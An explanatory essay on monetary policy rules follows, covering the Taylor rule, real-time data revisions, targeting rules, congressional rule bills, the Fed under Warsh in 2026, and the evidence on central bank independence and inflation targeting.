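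Dropping the promise did little harm in 2025. Inflation had been above 2 percent for more than four years, so there was no shortfall to make up and nobody was relying on the Fed to allow extra inflation. The Fed may want to make the same promise again if its rate returns to zero, and the 2025 statement allows it to use its "full range of tools" in that event. People would then have to believe that the Fed will hold rates down after the slump ends, perhaps for years. They will know that the last such promise lasted five years and that the Fed's strategy includes a regular occasion to change course. In the same speech, Powell in effect promised to use discretion. He said that monetary policy is "not on a preset course", that officials would decide solely on their reading of the data and the outlook, and that they would "never deviate from that approach".

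## The Taylor rule and its limits

Powell's promise to follow the data didn't tell people how far any given figure would move the Fed's interest rate. An instrument rule does, because it is a formula that gives the interest rate from observed data. The best-known one appears in John Taylor's *Discretion versus policy rules in practice* (1993). Taylor, an economist at Stanford University, wrote it for the federal funds rate, as the short-term rate that the Fed steers is called:

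i = 2 + π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5x

Here i is the federal funds rate, π is inflation over the past year and x is the output gap. The first 2 is Taylor's figure for the neutral rate, the real interest rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. The 2 in the brackets is the inflation target. With inflation on target and no output gap, the rule gives a federal funds rate of 4 percent. If inflation is 4 percent and the output gap is 1 percent, it gives 2 + 4 + 1 + 0.5, or 7.5 percent.

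### Why the rate must rise by more than inflation

In Taylor's formula, each extra point of inflation adds 1.5 points to the interest rate. That number has to be above 1 because spending depends on the real interest rate. Suppose inflation rises from 2 to 4 percent and the bank raises its rate by only half as much, from 4 to 5 percent. The real rate then falls from 2 percent to 1, which makes borrowing cheaper just when the bank needs to slow spending.

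In a simple economy with a neutral real rate of 2 percent, inflation rises each year by half a point for every point that the real rate is below neutral, and falls by half a point for every point above. Say inflation has gone from 2 percent to 4. If the central bank raises its rate by only half a point for each point of inflation, from 4 percent to 5, the real rate falls to 1 and inflation rises to 4.5 percent the next year and 5.1 percent the year after. If the bank follows Taylor's formula, it raises its rate to 7 percent, the real rate goes to 3, and inflation falls to 3.5 percent and then 3.1. Economists call the requirement that the bank raise its rate by more than one point for each point of inflation the Taylor principle.

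The other parts of the formula have less support. Taylor drew on a comparison of nine economic models, in which formulas that reacted to prices and output did better than formulas that reacted to the exchange rate or the money supply. His own model of seven large economies suggested that most of them should react to both prices and output. The research did not establish how strongly they should react, so he picked round numbers and called the result "hypothetical but representative". The formula closely matched what the Fed had done from 1987 to 1992, except in 1987, when the Fed cut rates after the stock market crash.

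### A guide that commits nobody

Taylor suggested that the Fed's staff put the interest rate given by his formula, or a range of rates from several formulas, into the briefing papers for each policy meeting. He didn't want the Fed to set rates by computer. He also described a looser approach, in which the Fed would agree on the principles behind the formula without adopting its numbers. He modelled this on patent law, which gives inventors a right for a fixed number of years and leaves the details to officials and courts.

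Taylor's example of a justified departure from the rule was the oil shock that followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990. Government economists estimated that a temporary 50 percent rise in oil prices would raise the general price level by about 1 percent and later lower output by about as much. Following the formula exactly would have added up to 1.5 percentage points to the interest rate. Taylor thought that would have been a mistake, because the shock looked temporary. The price of oil for immediate delivery had risen by about $25 a barrel, while the price for delivery in December 1991 had risen by only about $4.

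This was good judgement, but the Fed also judged the inflation of 2021 to be temporary and was wrong. If officials may set a rule aside whenever they think a shock is temporary, how well the rule works depends on how good their forecasts are.

The formula also doesn't remove the temptation to create surprise inflation, since a central bank could publish it and then set a lower rate than it prescribes. Taylor acknowledged that policymakers must commit to a rule for at least several years to gain credibility from it. The formula can give outsiders an easy way to check the bank's decisions, but only if everyone who applies it gets the same answer.

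### The figures change afterwards

The output gap can't be observed. Economists have to estimate how much the economy could sustainably produce, and statisticians keep revising their figures for what it did produce. Orphanides (1997), in *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, measured how much this matters. He worked at the Fed and had the forecasts its staff prepared for policy meetings between 1987 and 1992, so he could calculate what Taylor's formula would have given at the time.

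With the figures available at the time, the Taylor rule often gave a quite different interest rate from the one Taylor had found. Fed staff had thought that output was on average 1.25 percent below its sustainable level, but the 1994 data put the shortfall at only 0.23 percent. That difference alone lowers the rule's rate by half a point. In the worst quarter the two versions were almost 2 points apart, and revisions within a single year could change the rate by as much as 1.7 points. With the original figures, the rule described the Fed's behavior less well than simply assuming the rate would stay the same as in the previous quarter.

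The revisions can even change the direction of a departure from the rule. On the figures officials had in 1992, the Fed's rate was above the formula's, but on revised figures it was below, which some observers explained as a sensible response to financial strains. Anyone who had praised or punished the Fed for being lenient that year would have been mistaken.

*Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation* (Orphanides, 2000) extended the argument to the 1970s. Using data published during that decade, Orphanides found that the Taylor rule's interest rates were similar to those the Fed set while inflation was climbing. If he is right, a Fed bound to the rule would have made much the same mistake. Taylor replied that serious economists had not believed the official estimates of sustainable output, which he thought politics had inflated. *Taylor Rules and the Great Inflation* (Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy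 and Papell, 2009) tested the claim with output gaps based on economic research published in the 1970s. It pointed out that if the rule would have produced that inflation, the Fed could hardly use it as a guide to good policy.

One way around the problem is the "first-difference" rule, which needs no such estimates. Based on a suggestion by Orphanides, it starts from last quarter's interest rate and adjusts it for inflation and for the change in unemployment over the past year. The Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) cautions that this sort of rule often makes employment and inflation more volatile than Taylor's does. *Monetary policy in real time situations*, which compares several countries, proposes ways to correct the data before using them but is still sceptical of simple formulas in practice.

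### Several formulas, several answers

On July 28, 2026, the Fed's target range was 3.5 to 3.75 percent. That day, the American Institute for Economic Research's *Monetary Rules Report* (2026) calculated a rate of 6.01 percent from Taylor's original formula and 4.24 percent from a modified version. Two formulas based on nominal GDP, the money value of everything the economy produces, gave 4.25 and 3.76 percent. The original formula had given 4.66 percent that spring, according to The Daily Economy's *Supply Shocks Plus Inflation Bind the Fed's Hands*.

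The estimate of the neutral rate alone can substantially change the interest rate the Taylor rule prescribes. Taylor set the neutral rate at 2 percent because that was close to the economy's growth rate. Many economists now think it is lower, and lowering the estimate by half a point lowers the prescribed rate by the same amount.

Taylor accepts this point and tries to make use of it by suggesting that policymakers be shown a band of answers. All four July figures were above the Fed's range, so they all implied that the rate was too low, though by different amounts. Cochrane, Taylor and Wieland add that a simple formula should come reasonably close to the best in many different models, since nobody knows which is right, even if it isn't the best in any of them. That is a good reason to choose a formula carefully, but it doesn't help if a central bank picks its formula after seeing the answers,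 because a choice between 3.76 and 6.01 percent lets it defend almost any decision it wants to make.

### Svensson's alternative

In his 2003 article *What Is Wrong with Taylor Rules?*, Svensson objected that a central bank knows much more than the inflation and output figures in Taylor's formula. It may know that a large tax increase is coming next year or that several banks are close to failing. A bank that committed itself to following the formula exactly would have to ignore this information until it showed up in those figures.

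He wanted the bank to commit instead to its objectives and to a condition, called a targeting rule, that its forecasts must satisfy. In the previous section's example, the best plan after a cost shock was a targeting rule, under which the output gap should change each year by −2 times inflation. The rule doesn't specify an interest rate, so if banks start to fail, the central bank uses everything it knows to judge how far to cut its rate to meet the condition.

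A targeting rule handles surprises better than a formula does, but it is harder to enforce. Anyone can use published figures to check a central bank against Taylor's formula. To check a targeting rule, outsiders have to judge the bank's forecasts, and a bank that wants a boom can forecast low inflation. An honest bank's forecasts can also be wrong, as the Fed's were in 2021.

Cochrane and his coauthors answer that the ideal policy in any model responds to every shock, but they doubt that a real central bank could carry it out, or that people would understand it if it did. Taylor answered in 1993 that a rule can leave room for judgement as long as officials don't start from scratch at every meeting.

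Supporters of rules also cite historical evidence. *Historical Performance of Rule Like Monetary Policy* (2023) describes an earlier American study that compared periods when the Fed stayed close to a formula with periods when it didn't. The economy did better in the rule-based periods on all six measures, whichever of three formulas the researchers used. But there are only a few such periods, and the comparison doesn't establish that following a formula caused the better results, because a central bank will find it easier to stay close to a formula when little is going wrong. Cochrane and colleagues acknowledge that economists disagree about which periods to count as rule-based.

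### The House bills of 2015 and 2017

Congress had shown an interest in rules before. While Alan Greenspan chaired the Fed, the Congressional Research Service's *Formulation of Monetary Policy by the Federal Reserve* reported that some members were dissatisfied with the Fed's use of discretion and were looking for alternatives. The House of Representatives passed the Fed Oversight Reform and Modernization Act in November 2015 and similar provisions as part of the Financial CHOICE Act in June 2017, but the Senate passed neither bill.

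These bills would have required the Fed to send Congress a formula for its interest rate, including the coefficients, within 48 hours after each policy meeting. The Fed could have written the formula itself, but it would have had to explain any difference from a reference rule, Taylor's 1993 formula. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, would have checked compliance. The Fed could have departed from its formula if market conditions changed, as long as it explained why and sent Congress a new version.

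Janet Yellen, then the Fed chair, opposed the 2015 bill in a letter to House leaders. She argued that simple formulas leave out too much, and that following one in the years after the 2008 crisis, when interest rates were near zero, would have kept unemployment higher. She also thought the audits would expose interest-rate decisions to short-term political pressure.

The first objection is weaker than it looks, because the Fed could have written a formula that allowed for rates stuck at zero. The second is harder to answer. The bills resembled Flood and Isard's escape clause, because they let the Fed depart from its formula if it accepted an uncomfortable hearing. But members of Congress often want lower interest rates, and they could have made the hearing just as uncomfortable when the Fed set rates higher than its formula prescribed. That would have strengthened the temptation to keep rates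 too low, which rules are supposed to remove.

The Fed could have revised its formula after any meeting, so it isn't clear how firmly the bills would have bound it. Dwyer points out that people can benefit from a rule that can be revised, as long as it changes rarely compared with their own plans and contracts.

Taylor (2017) concluded that central bank independence is crucial for good policy but hasn't been enough to prevent swings away from rules, and he suggested fuller reporting on how central banks use them. Some of that reporting began in July 2017, without a law requiring it, when the Fed added a discussion of policy rules to its regular report to Congress. The report now shows past interest rates alongside the rates calculated from four rules. The Fed says in its 2026 report that policymakers routinely consult such rules but that practical considerations make it undesirable to follow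 any single one strictly.

### What the formulas gave in 2021 and 2022

The Fed's version of Taylor's formula uses unemployment in place of the output gap. It adds a percentage point to the interest rate for each percentage point that unemployment is below its sustainable level. It also uses core inflation, which leaves out food and energy prices. The table applies this version to approximate figures from the time, with a neutral real rate of 0.5 percent and sustainable unemployment of 4 percent, close to Fed officials' estimates then.

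| Quarter | Core inflation | Unemployment | Formula's rate | Fed's range at the end of the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2021 | 1.5 | 6.2 | −0.5 | 0 to 0.25 |
| Second, 2021 | 3.4 | 5.9 | 2.7 | 0 to 0.25 |
| Third, 2021 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 0 to 0.25 |
| Fourth, 2021 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 6.2 | 0 to 0.25 |
| Second, 2022 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 1.5 to 1.75 |
| Fourth, 2022 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 7.0 | 4.25 to 4.5 |

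At the beginning of 2021 the Fed's rate was about what the Taylor rule prescribed. By the end of the year it was 6 percentage points below the rule's rate, and the Fed didn't begin raising it until March 2022. The choice of formula hardly affects the conclusion that the rate was too low. The first-difference rule, for example, gives about 4 percent for the end of 2021, still well above the Fed's rate. In a 2026 Bloomberg column, Clive Crook concludes from the Fed's own reports that it had a lot of explaining to do from the middle of 2021.

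The numbers for 2022 overstate how far the Fed would have had to raise rates. As the Fed warns in its report, they are based on the economy as it was, and inflation would probably have been lower if the Fed had started raising rates a year earlier. The Fed also brought inflation down a long way with a rate that peaked between 5.25 and 5.5 percent, not 7 percent, though inflation still hadn't returned to 2 percent by the autumn of 2026.

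The fourth formula in the Fed's report supports the delay. When Taylor's formula gives a rate below zero, this version adds up the shortfall and then holds the actual rate down until the Fed has made it up. The quarterly shortfalls for 2020 and early 2021 total about 13 points. Staying near zero for the rest of 2021 would have made up about 12 of them, which points to a first increase in early 2022, when the Fed did raise rates.

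This formula is a formal version of the promise to keep policy loose after a slump, so economists had a respectable case for it. But it would have kept the rate near zero while core inflation was above 4 percent. The Fed also hadn't announced in advance that it would use the formula, so nobody could have relied on it or held the Fed to it.

### The Fed under Warsh

Kevin Warsh became chairman of the Fed in May 2026. In *In Our Time* (Warsh, 2026), a speech that August, he declined to commit to an explicit formula. He said he wished that something like a Taylor rule "could be rigorously relied upon", but that economists didn't yet know enough and the factors that matter most change over time. He promised to work on "more robust rules to guide policy decisions".

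Warsh also wants less forward guidance in normal times. He argues that near-promises about interest rates make it harder for officials to change their minds, and that forward guidance in 2021 might have slowed the response to inflation. He adds that if investors take their lead from the Fed while the Fed looks to market prices for information, both are more likely to miss something new. However, he describes the 2 percent inflation target as "firm" and "fixed".

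The formulas in the Fed's July report gave rates a little above its target range for the first quarter of 2026. In September the Fed raised the range to between 3.75 and 4 percent. In his opening statement at that month's press conference, Warsh put core inflation at about 3.2 percent and unemployment at about 4.1 percent. With those figures and a sustainable unemployment rate of 4.2 percent, the Fed's version of Taylor's formula gives 4.9 percent if the neutral rate is 1 percent, and 5.9 percent if it is 2 percent, as Taylor originally assumed.

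Warsh did offer a standard for action. The Fed must be confident that underlying inflation is moving toward its objective "clearly and at sufficient speed". This is closer to a targeting rule than to a formula, but Warsh hasn't said what speed is sufficient, so officials can decide at each meeting whether they have met the standard. In June, Mint's *Kevin Warsh wants the US Fed to speak less* had already warned that obscuring how the Fed responds to data would make price stability harder to achieve. Crook suggested a middle course, in which the Fed starts from a formula and explains any departure from it. He cited Loretta Mester, a former president of the Cleveland Fed, who thought it wouldn't be a big step to use the formulas in the Fed's report as a benchmark for explaining decisions.

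In October the Fed left its rate unchanged, although Warsh said inflation was too high. He wanted to wait for more information before the December meeting. According to Mint's *Warsh is changing the Fed. Its inflation problem remains*, he didn't explain which developments might change policymakers' minds.

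## What the evidence says about independence and inflation targets

The remedies described so far are based on the idea that central banks are tempted to inflate, and the main evidence for it is the inflation of the 1970s. American consumer prices rose by less than 2 percent in 1965, about 9 percent in 1975 and more than 13 percent in 1980, though no official claimed to want this. Even if time inconsistency wasn't the cause, independence and inflation targets may have helped to bring inflation down for other reasons.

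### Do central bankers want a boom?

Alan Blinder doubted that anyone at the Fed was pressing for more output than the economy could sustain. He also thought the temptation to do so was easy to resist. As Chappell and McGregor (2003) summarize his argument in *Did Time Inconsistency Contribute to the Great Inflation?*, officials who understand that they can't hold unemployment below its natural rate for long will not try. In *Monetary Policy Today* (2006), Blinder considered the debate about inflation bias over, "although others may disagree".

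John Taylor raised a related objection in 1983, in a comment on Barro and Gordon's paper about reputation. He pointed out that societies have solved similar problems, such as the temptation to cancel patents. He argued that people would presumably have found a way to secure low inflation too if the case for it were as obvious to them as it is in the model. But patents last because courts enforce them and a legislature would have to repeal the law. Nothing comparable protected low inflation in the United States in 1983, so the patent example shows that commitment is possible, but not that monetary policy had it.

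Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini answered Blinder more directly. According to Chappell and McGregor, they argued that the theory doesn't predict that a central bank will try to surprise anyone. In the worked example, the bank delivers 2 percent inflation because people expect it and delivering zero would cause a recession. An official trying to avoid that recession could honestly deny wanting a boom.

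This explains the persistence of high inflation better than its origin. If the bank aims only for sustainable output, so that k is zero, its best choice in the example is to set inflation at a third of the rate people expect. If people expect last year's rate to continue, inflation of 9 percent falls to 3 percent after one year and 1 percent after two. A bank that cared far more about output, with L at 9 instead of 0.5, would still reduce inflation, but halving it would take more than six years. A fifteen-year rise in inflation must therefore have another cause.

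Alex Cukierman found that a central bank can have an inflation bias without aiming above sustainable output, if it minds slumps more than booms and must act before knowing which is coming. Suppose a shock is equally likely to raise or lower output by 4 percent, and the bank cares only about shortfalls. A little extra inflation would soften the slump without harming output in the boom. With L at 0.5, the bank chooses 1 percent inflation, but people expect it, so output is no higher on average. Blinder asks why a central bank should dislike very low unemployment if inflation stays low, and concedes that Cukierman's result may be the best reason. The Fed adopted roughly this kind of goal in 2020, when it promised to respond to "shortfalls" of employment.

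### What Fed officials said in the 1970s

Chappell and McGregor read the detailed records of the Fed's policy committee from 1970 to 1978, when Arthur Burns was chairman. While collecting data on members' policy preferences, they noticed that many passages fitted the theory of time inconsistency.

In May 1975, Boston Fed president Frank Morris said that the committee could not defend 5 percent growth before Congress, even as a way to restrain inflation. In July 1977, a staff economist explained that 6.25 percent unemployment was better than it looked because the labor force had changed. Governor Charles Partee replied that he had heard nothing in Washington to suggest anyone would accept it. Officials also treated wage contracts as given. In October 1974, several wanted to ease policy discreetly so that people would not conclude the Fed had given up fighting inflation. In January 1978, Lawrence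 Roos of the St. Louis Fed compared the committee to an alcoholic who takes a small drink at each meeting and always intends to stop later.

These passages contain most of the elements of the model, but the desire for lower unemployment came largely from politicians. In Barro and Gordon's model, the central bank wants more output because taxes and monopoly hold it too low, whereas Burns was worried about the White House. President Richard Nixon imposed wage and price controls in August 1971, which Chappell and McGregor interpret as a way to fight inflation without risking a recession before the 1972 election. In January 1977 Burns, who hoped that the new president, Jimmy Carter, would reappoint him, warned that slower money growth would look like an attempt to frustrate the new administration.

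Other economists have drawn the opposite conclusion from the Fed's records. J. Bradford DeLong found no sign that the time-inconsistency problem played any part in the Fed's deliberations, and Thomas Mayer thought it would be hard to write a reasonable history of Fed policy that gave it a major role. DeLong's test is too strict, because a committee can face the problem without naming it, and Kydland and Prescott published their argument only in 1977. But Chappell and McGregor also had to choose which passages to use, and they acknowledge that their method can't rigorously test one explanation against another.

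The main rival explanation is that the Fed made mistakes. Mayer found that it kept predicting too little inflation and too much unemployment, and Orphanides blames errors in estimating how much the economy could produce. Chappell and McGregor answer that the committee knew it was risking more inflation, and that it should have corrected its mistakes once inflation appeared. Their own figures weaken the second point. They cite Robert Gordon's 1981 estimate that the natural rate of unemployment had been 4.7 percent in the mid-1960s, close to what economists believed during the 1970s. In 1993 he revised that estimate to 5.6 percent, so economists took more than a decade to correct an error of almost a percentage point.

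The two explanations are harder to separate than either side suggests, because a bank that overestimates sustainable output will aim above the true level, which in the model has the same effect as a positive k. But they call for different remedies. Better estimates would fix the mistake, which an independent Fed using the same figures might also have made. Independence would have helped with political pressure, which would have remained even if the estimates were right.

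### Ireland's test

Ireland (1998), in *Does the Time-Consistency Problem Explain the Behavior of Inflation*, derived a statistical test from Barro and Gordon's model. In his version, the Fed wants unemployment to be a fixed fraction of the natural rate. When the natural rate rises, the gap between it and the Fed's target widens, and so does the inflation bias. Inflation and unemployment should therefore follow a common trend over the decades, even if they diverge for a year or two.

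Quarterly US data from 1960 to mid-1997 supported this prediction. Inflation and unemployment both drifted up until the early 1980s and then down, and two tests found the long-run link between them that the theory requires. Nonejad, in *Reproducing the results in "Does the time-consistency problem explain the behavior"*, obtained the same central results using a different statistical method but the same model.

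The estimated effect is too small to explain the whole rise in inflation. In Ireland's estimates, a one-point rise in the natural rate of unemployment adds about 1.15 points to inflation. In Gordon's 1981 figures, the natural rate rose from 4.7 percent to 5.4 percent between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s, which would add 0.8 points, but inflation rose by more than 7 points. Ireland infers the natural rate from unemployment, which allows larger changes in the rate, but even a 3-point rise would account for only about 3.5 points of inflation.

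The estimates also imply that a point of surprise inflation lowers unemployment by only 0.15 points. The Fed would therefore produce this much inflation only if it put nearly eight times as much weight on its unemployment goal as on its inflation goal, which would be odd for a central bank. Ireland warns that his estimates are too imprecise to show that unemployment received the greater weight.

The theory failed badly over shorter periods. Ireland compared his six-parameter model with an unrestricted version that has sixteen. A test statistic above about 30 would reject the theory's restrictions at the strictest conventional level, and his was 275. The theory implies that inflation departs from its long-run relation with unemployment only at random, but the actual departures lasted for long stretches. Ireland argues that nobody should expect three simple equations to capture quarterly movements.

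The result also seems to hold only for the United States. Inflation followed much the same path in many rich countries, rising from low levels in the 1960s to a peak in the 1970s or early 1980s and then falling. *Testing Commitment Models of Monetary Policy* argues that an explanation of one country's trend ought to work for the others, and finds that Peter Ireland's model fits only the American data. Doyle and Lam write in *Is the New Keynesian Explanation of the Great Dis-Inflation Consistent* that all the major theories are broadly consistent with the American record, so researchers tend to choose among them by judging which is plausible.

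DeLong and Taylor had argued in 1997 that the inflation of the 1970s came from a mistaken belief that policymakers could exploit the Phillips curve, and that economists had since learned better. In Ireland's model, the Fed had learned nothing, and inflation had fallen only because the natural rate of unemployment happened to fall. He expected high inflation to return with the next run of bad luck unless the Fed received a firmer mandate. After the 2008 financial crisis, unemployment stayed above 8 percent for more than three years, and inflation mostly ran below 2 percent. Most economists regard that as a deep slump rather than a large rise in the natural rate, so the episode neither refutes the theory nor supports it.

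### The cost of the Volcker disinflation

Paul Volcker became chairman of the Fed in August 1979 and tightened policy sharply that October. In theory, the rise in unemployment that followed indicates how little people believed him. If they had trusted the Fed to bring inflation down, they would have built less inflation into wages and prices, and unemployment would hardly have needed to rise. If they waited to see inflation fall first, the Fed would have had to bring it down through a slump.

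US consumer price inflation fell from about 10.3 percent in 1981 to 3.6 percent in 1985. Unemployment averaged 9.7, 9.6, 7.5 and 7.2 percent in the four years from 1982. If the sustainable rate was 6 percent, the excess over those years adds up to 10 percentage points, or about 1.5 for each point by which inflation fell. In the hypothetical economy of the first section, where people expected last year's inflation to continue, the excess was 1 point for each point of inflation.

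People had good reason to doubt that the Fed would bring inflation down. When a recession began in 1980, the Fed let its interest rate fall from more than 17 percent in April to about 9 percent in July, although inflation was still above 10 percent. Investors stayed doubtful for years. The yield on ten-year government bonds averaged more than 12 percent in 1984, when inflation was about 4 percent, perhaps because investors feared inflation would return.

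Not all of this excess unemployment reflects a lack of credibility. Many union contracts ran for three years, so raises agreed in 1980 were still taking effect in 1982, even if the unions had since come to expect lower inflation. The estimate also depends on the sustainable rate of unemployment, and falls to 0.9 for each point of inflation if that rate was 7 percent instead of 6. The experience suggests that announcements alone did little to lower expected inflation, but it doesn't show how much less unemployment would have resulted if people had fully trusted the Fed.

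### Countries with independent central banks

If the theory is right, countries that protect their central banks from politicians should have less inflation without losing output. Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared sixteen rich countries and found this pattern. Germany and Switzerland, with the most independent central banks, had average inflation of about 3 percent between 1955 and 1988. In New Zealand, Italy and Spain, where governments had much more control, it was about 7 to 8.5 percent. Political control seemed to make little difference to the level or variability of growth and unemployment.

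The second finding fits Barro and Gordon's model, in which the inflation bias produces no extra output, but it fits Rogoff's less well. Rogoff's conservative banker keeps inflation low by responding less to shocks, so output should vary more in countries that appoint one. The difference is small in the worked example and may be undetectable among sixteen countries. Alternatively, the independent banks may have been avoiding political pressure without being unusually strict.

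Credibility should also let a central bank reduce inflation with less lost output. Adam Posen (1998), in *Central Bank Independence and Disinflationary Credibility*, compared disinflations in rich countries and found that output losses were no smaller where the central bank was more independent. If independence lowers inflation, it may be because independent banks are willing to cause recessions rather than because people believe in advance that they will bring inflation down.

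### Measuring independence

Most early studies relied on the wording of central bank laws. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, coded the laws of up to 72 countries, 51 of them developing, for four periods between 1950 and 1989. They scored sixteen features of each law from 0 to 1 and combined the scores into a weighted index.

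| Part of the law | Weight | What earns the highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and tenure of the governor | 20% | A term of more than eight years, appointment by the bank's own board, no provision for dismissal |
| Who makes policy | 15% | The bank alone sets policy and has the final word on its legal objectives |
| Stated objective | 15% | Price stability is the main or only goal, and the bank prevails in a conflict |
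| Lending to the government | 50% | No lending, or lending on strict terms that the bank controls |

Half of the index therefore measures whether a government can borrow from its central bank. Such borrowing matters a great deal for inflation, especially in poor countries, where governments often pay their bills with new money. It has less to do with the temptation to create jobs through surprise inflation, the main subject of the theory. A country could score highly by banning central bank loans to the government, even if its finance minister set interest rates.

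Laws can also differ from practice. Only West Germany and the Philippines had an unequivocal legal mandate for price stability, and they had very different inflation histories. Cukierman and his colleagues therefore sent a questionnaire to specialists in 23 countries and counted how often countries changed their central bank governors. Their article opens with a children's story in which Frog ties up a box of cookies with string and puts it on a high shelf to stop himself and Toad from eating them, but Toad points out that they could climb the ladder to get the cookies.

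Legal central bank independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. Among developing countries, inflation was higher in those that changed central bank governors more often. Argentina changed governors almost once a year.

Governor turnover is also a flawed measure of central bank independence. A government may dismiss its governor because inflation is high, in which case inflation causes the turnover. A governor who does whatever the minister wants may keep his job for decades, making the bank look independent. *Inflation in Developing Countries* (2001), which used a larger sample that included the 1990s, found that turnover was often no longer a significant predictor of inflation after controlling for other influences. Where it was significant, the result depended on including countries with very high inflation, where reverse causation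 is most likely. More recent estimates suggest that legal reforms to increase independence did reduce inflation, by between 1 and 6 percentage points in most developing countries.

### Does independence cause low inflation?

The correlation between central bank independence and low inflation in rich countries could exist even if independence had no effect on inflation. German voters strongly opposed inflation after the hyperinflation of 1923, and would have punished a government that allowed much of it whether or not the Bundesbank, the country's central bank, was independent. Their opposition also made it easy to grant the bank independence and hard to take it away. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* raises this objection, suggesting that researchers have found only the immediate reason for low inflation and that the deeper reason is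 who supports keeping it low.

The report adds that the studies mix two periods. Until the early 1970s most rich countries fixed their exchange rates against the dollar, so they tended to import American inflation however independent their own central banks were. Alesina and Summers's averages begin in 1955, so for about half of the period most of these banks had limited freedom to choose their own inflation rate. That could hide some of the effect of independence, or the differences could come from a few years of large oil shocks after the fixed rates ended. The report also criticizes the way researchers turn legal wording into numbers. Even so, Macmillan's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*, the caption of a textbook chart of Alesina and Summers's data, says that independent banks "tend to produce" lower inflation, a causal claim that sixteen points on a chart can't establish.

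Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron (1997), in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?*, tried to separate the effect of central bank independence from other influences, such as how much a country trades and how much revenue its government stands to gain from inflation. They found that these influences mattered more than institutions did, and that independence was relatively unimportant. Their result doesn't prove that independence is useless, because a control variable can absorb part of its effect. For instance, a government with large debts may refuse to make its central bank independent.

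Klomp and de Haan (2010), in *Inflation and Central Bank Independence*, combined the results of 59 studies in a meta-regression, a method for finding which features of studies explain their differing results. They found significant publication bias, meaning that journals were more likely to print some kinds of result than others, but after allowing for it they still found a real link between independence and lower inflation. In another version of the paper, with the same title, they report that the link in rich countries is sensitive to the period and to the measure of independence, and that studies with no control variables are biased. The only control that weakened the link combined independence with features of the labor market. A large national union knows that its wage demands will affect what the central bank does, so independence may work differently where such unions set pay.

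Iwasaki and Uegaki (2015), in *Central Bank Independence and Inflation in Transition Economies*, compared 282 estimates from studies of formerly communist countries and of other countries, and found the same negative link between independence and inflation in both groups. This makes it unlikely that the correlation is an accident of one sample. It is weaker evidence that independence lowers inflation, because if all 59 studies leave out the public's dislike of inflation, averaging their results doesn't correct for it.

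A further difficulty is that most governments reformed their central banks during the same decades. Romelli's *The political economy of reforms in Central Bank design*, whose index covers 154 countries from 1972 to 2017, finds a general move towards independence. Inflation also fell almost everywhere after the early 1980s, including in countries that changed their laws late. Researchers can compare early reformers with late ones, but governments don't choose the date of reform at random. Many acted after a bout of high inflation, when inflation was likely to fall anyway.

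The evidence is strongest that rich countries with legally independent central banks tend to have lower inflation, even after some adjustment for other differences. There is fairly good evidence that a government gives up little output by granting independence. There is much weaker evidence that passing an independence law would lower inflation in a country whose voters and ministers don't care about inflation.

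### Inflation targets and the countries that adopted them

The same problem arises with inflation targets. New Zealand's target took effect in 1990, several other rich countries soon followed, and inflation fell in all of them. *Does Inflation Targeting Matter?* (Ball and Sheridan, 2003) compared seven rich countries that adopted targets in the early 1990s with thirteen that didn't. Average inflation fell further in the countries with targets, but it had also been higher there to begin with.

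Countries that have done unusually badly tend to do better afterwards, whatever they try, because part of their bad result was bad luck. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Suppose two countries normally have 4 percent inflation, but bad luck has pushed one to 8 percent. That country adopts an inflation target and returns to 4 percent, while the other adopts nothing and stays at 4. The target appears to have halved inflation even though it had no effect. When Ball and Sheridan allowed for each country's starting point, they found no evidence that targets had improved inflation, output or interest rates.

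Their comparison also has a weakness in the opposite direction, because the countries without formal targets increasingly behaved as if they had them. Blinder reports that all eight rich countries in a 2005 survey of inflation targeters aimed for a midpoint of 2 or 2.5 percent. The European Central Bank, which didn't call itself an inflation targeter, aimed for inflation "below, but close to, 2%", and Blinder described the Fed's target of about 2 percent as all but announced. If both groups were doing nearly the same thing, the study could show that formally announcing a target adds little, but not whether aiming consistently at 2 percent helps.

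### Britain in May 1997

Britain is a cleaner test because it adopted the two remedies at different times. It introduced an inflation target in October 1992 but left interest-rate decisions with the chancellor of the exchequer, the finance minister. On May 6, 1997, five days after the Labour Party won a general election, the new chancellor, Gordon Brown, unexpectedly gave the Bank of England control of interest rates. The government continued to set the target.

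Bond prices show how investors reacted. Britain sells both ordinary government bonds and bonds whose payments rise with inflation. The difference between their yields is roughly the inflation investors expect, plus some compensation for the risk of being wrong. After the announcement, this measure of long-term expected inflation fell by about half a percentage point. Inflation itself had barely had time to change, and the inflation target already existed, so neither can explain the fall.

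In *Does Inflation Targeting Anchor Long-Run Inflation Expectations?*, Refet Gürkaynak, Andrew Levin and Eric Swanson (2010) found that before the Bank of England became independent in 1997, economic news moved the inflation that investors expected in Britain many years ahead. After independence it mostly didn't, which suggests that investors no longer saw one month's surprise as much of a guide to inflation a decade later. In the United States, which then had no formal target, such news still moved long-run expectations.

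The episode supports the theory better than any cross-country average, though it covers only one country. Labour had governed during the high inflation of the late 1970s, so investors may have worried about that party in particular, and a Conservative government making the same announcement might have gained less. The fall also followed a transfer of power that looked credible and that Parliament made law the next year, so it doesn't show what a less serious promise would achieve.

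### Long-run expectations from 2021 to 2023

The inflation that followed the pandemic tested people's trust in central banks. In the United States, consumer price inflation peaked at 9.1 percent in June 2022. In the University of Michigan's monthly survey, the typical household's forecast for the coming year reached 5.4 percent that spring, but its forecast for the next five to ten years stayed close to 3 percent, a little higher than before the pandemic. In 1980, the same survey found that households expected inflation of more than 8 percent over that longer period.

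Bond prices from 2021 to 2023 similarly implied inflation of roughly 2 to 2.7 percent for the five years beginning five years later. Investors apparently expected the Fed to bring inflation back near the target it had formally adopted in 2012, even though the Fed was slow to raise rates.

The disinflation also did far less damage to the economy than Volcker's. Inflation fell from 9.1 percent to about 3 percent within a year, and unemployment stayed below 4 percent. The theory's explanation is that the Fed had kept its promise for long enough that people didn't build 9 percent inflation into their long-term plans, so the Fed didn't need to prove itself through a recession.

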